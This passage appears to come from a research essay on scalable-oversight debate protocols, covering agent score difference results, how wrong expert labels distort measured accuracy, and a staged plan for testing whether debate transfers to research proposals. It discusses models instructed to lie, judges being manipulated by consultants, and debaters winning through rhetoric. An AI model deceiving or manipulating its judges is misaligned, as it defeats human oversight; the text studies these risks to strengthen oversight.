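Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems with invented wrong answers. GPT-4o mini judged debates between stronger models, some of which had a calculator. The scores below use a squared-error version of the measure, which runs from −2 to 2.

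| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, judge can ask questions (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

When both sides debated at the same time, the judge saw the same kind of exchange whichever answer the model defended, so the score is 4*p* − 2, where *p* is the judge's average confidence in the true answer. By this formula, average confidence was 81% for the judge alone and about 85% or 86% for these debates. The gain is small, and it comes from 100 questions and one judge, in an experiment that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe as demonstrative. The fall under consultancy is much larger. Sudhir and colleagues think the judge was easier to manipulate because it could question the consultant.

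The agent score difference still requires an answer key, because the experimenters must know which answer is true. It can, however, be used with planted flaws. A proposer defends the sound version of a proposal in one debate and the flawed version in another, and the difference in reward shows which version training would favour. Lying can still earn more reward on a few subjects when honesty earns more on average, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst scores too. The lying models in their experiments were instructed to lie, and a model that had learned to deceive might do it better.

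### How wrong labels hide a real effect

Mistakes in the labels can make a successful protocol look like a failure. In a hypothetical test, judges assess 200 proposals with consultancy and another 200 with debate. Their true accuracy is 65% with consultancy and 80% with debate, but 20% of the experts' labels are wrong at random.

A verdict agrees with the label if both are right or both are wrong. If the true accuracy is *a*, the measured accuracy is therefore

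$$0.8a + 0.2(1-a) = 0.2 + 0.6a.$$

This gives 59% for consultancy and 68% for debate, so the 15-point gap shrinks to 9 points. The standard error of the measured gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.59 \times 0.41}{200} + \frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{200}} \approx 0.048,$$

or 4.8 points. The gap is only 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. With perfect labels it would have been 3.4 standard errors. To get the same strength of evidence from the faulty labels, the experimenters would need about 660 proposals in each group.

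A cheaper option is to have three experts label each proposal and use the majority vote. If they made independent mistakes at the same rate, this would reduce wrong labels from 20% to about 10% and raise the measured gap from 9 points to about 12. Another is to test both formats on the same 200 proposals, which would help if their verdicts usually agreed. For example, if debate corrected 36 wrong verdicts and made 6 right ones wrong, the measured 9-point gap would be about 2.8 standard errors, even with the original labels.

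None of this works when the experts and the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose the wrong labels all come from a shared misconception that affects 40 of the 200 proposals, and that judges in the consultancy group usually hold it too, while debate usually corrects it.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts on the 160 correctly labelled proposals | 126 | 128 |
| Right verdicts on the 40 wrongly labelled proposals | 4 | 32 |
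| True accuracy | 65% | 80% |
| Measured accuracy | 81% | 68% |

Consultancy now appears to be 13 points better than debate, although it is actually 15 points worse. Its judges get credit for 36 verdicts that repeat the experts' mistake, while debate's judges lose credit for 32 verdicts that correct it. Random errors would shrink debate's lead but preserve it on average, whereas shared errors can reverse the result, and a larger test would only make experimenters more confident in the wrong conclusion. This risk is the best reason to include finished research, whose results don't depend so directly on what experts believe.

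### Relaxing one feature at a time

If experimenters moved straight from programming problems to research proposals and debate failed, they wouldn't know why. Elasky and colleagues plan to relax the features their experiments held fixed, including the length of the work and the absence of training. A test of protocol transfer could relax such features in stages, starting from a programming task on which debate already works. In that task, the verdict is yes or no, a single flaw is enough to decide it, the answer is short, and nobody trains the models on the verdicts.

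Experimenters should keep the debaters, judge and speaking rules the same as far as possible, and use answer-only judging and consultancy as baselines. At each stage, they should first check that the critic can classify the answers better than the judge.

1. Replace the yes-or-no verdict with a mark. Judges could mark short proofs out of ten, and specialists could mark the same proofs with a rubric. It would count for transfer if debate brought the judges' marks closer to the rubric, including on proofs of middling quality. If debate helped only to separate excellent proofs from worthless ones, that would suggest it depends on a clear-cut verdict.

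2. Replace the decisive flaw with several partial ones. Experimenters could write short reports on simulated data, so that they know how much each planted fault changes the result. Verdicts that followed the size of these changes would count for transfer. Verdicts that followed the number of objections, or how forcefully the critic made them, would count against it.

3. Make the work longer. The same kinds of fault could appear in reports of one page, ten pages and a hundred, or in coding sessions of increasing length. Debate should help more as the judge becomes less able to read everything, because the critic can point to the part that matters. It would count against transfer if the advantage disappeared with length, either because the critic missed the faults or because the judge couldn't check them in context.

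4. Train the models on the verdicts, using tasks whose faults the experimenters still know. It would count for transfer if the proposer's work improved and the judge went on telling sound work from flawed work. A rising reward with a falling agent score difference would count against it.

5. Move to real research. Debaters could argue about finished studies from after their training cut-off and about proposals that specialists have labelled. The strongest evidence for transfer would be a gain on both, including on results that surprised the specialists. A gain only on the specialists' labels might mean that debate had taught the judge to share their opinions.

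If debate fails, the feature that was just changed is the first one to suspect, though it may cause trouble only in combination with another. Experimenters can check this by returning to the programming task and changing only the suspect feature. They should also decide beforehand how large a gain they expect and make the test large enough to detect it. A 9-point gain that narrowly misses significance, as in the example with random errors, would be poor evidence against transfer.

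Success in the first three stages wouldn't predict success in the fourth. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning greatly narrowed the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning judges in how well they agreed with the gold-standard judge, but the models trained with the two kinds of judge still turned out very differently.

One check on training needs no labels. Kenton and colleagues had versions of Alice play against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Later versions won more often at first, but win rates became fairly stable after about 40% of training, roughly when accuracy on the mathematics problems levelled off. Developers could use the same comparison on fuzzy tasks to see when debaters stop getting better at winning. They would still need one of the substitutes above to find out whether the debaters were winning with better research or only better rhetoric.
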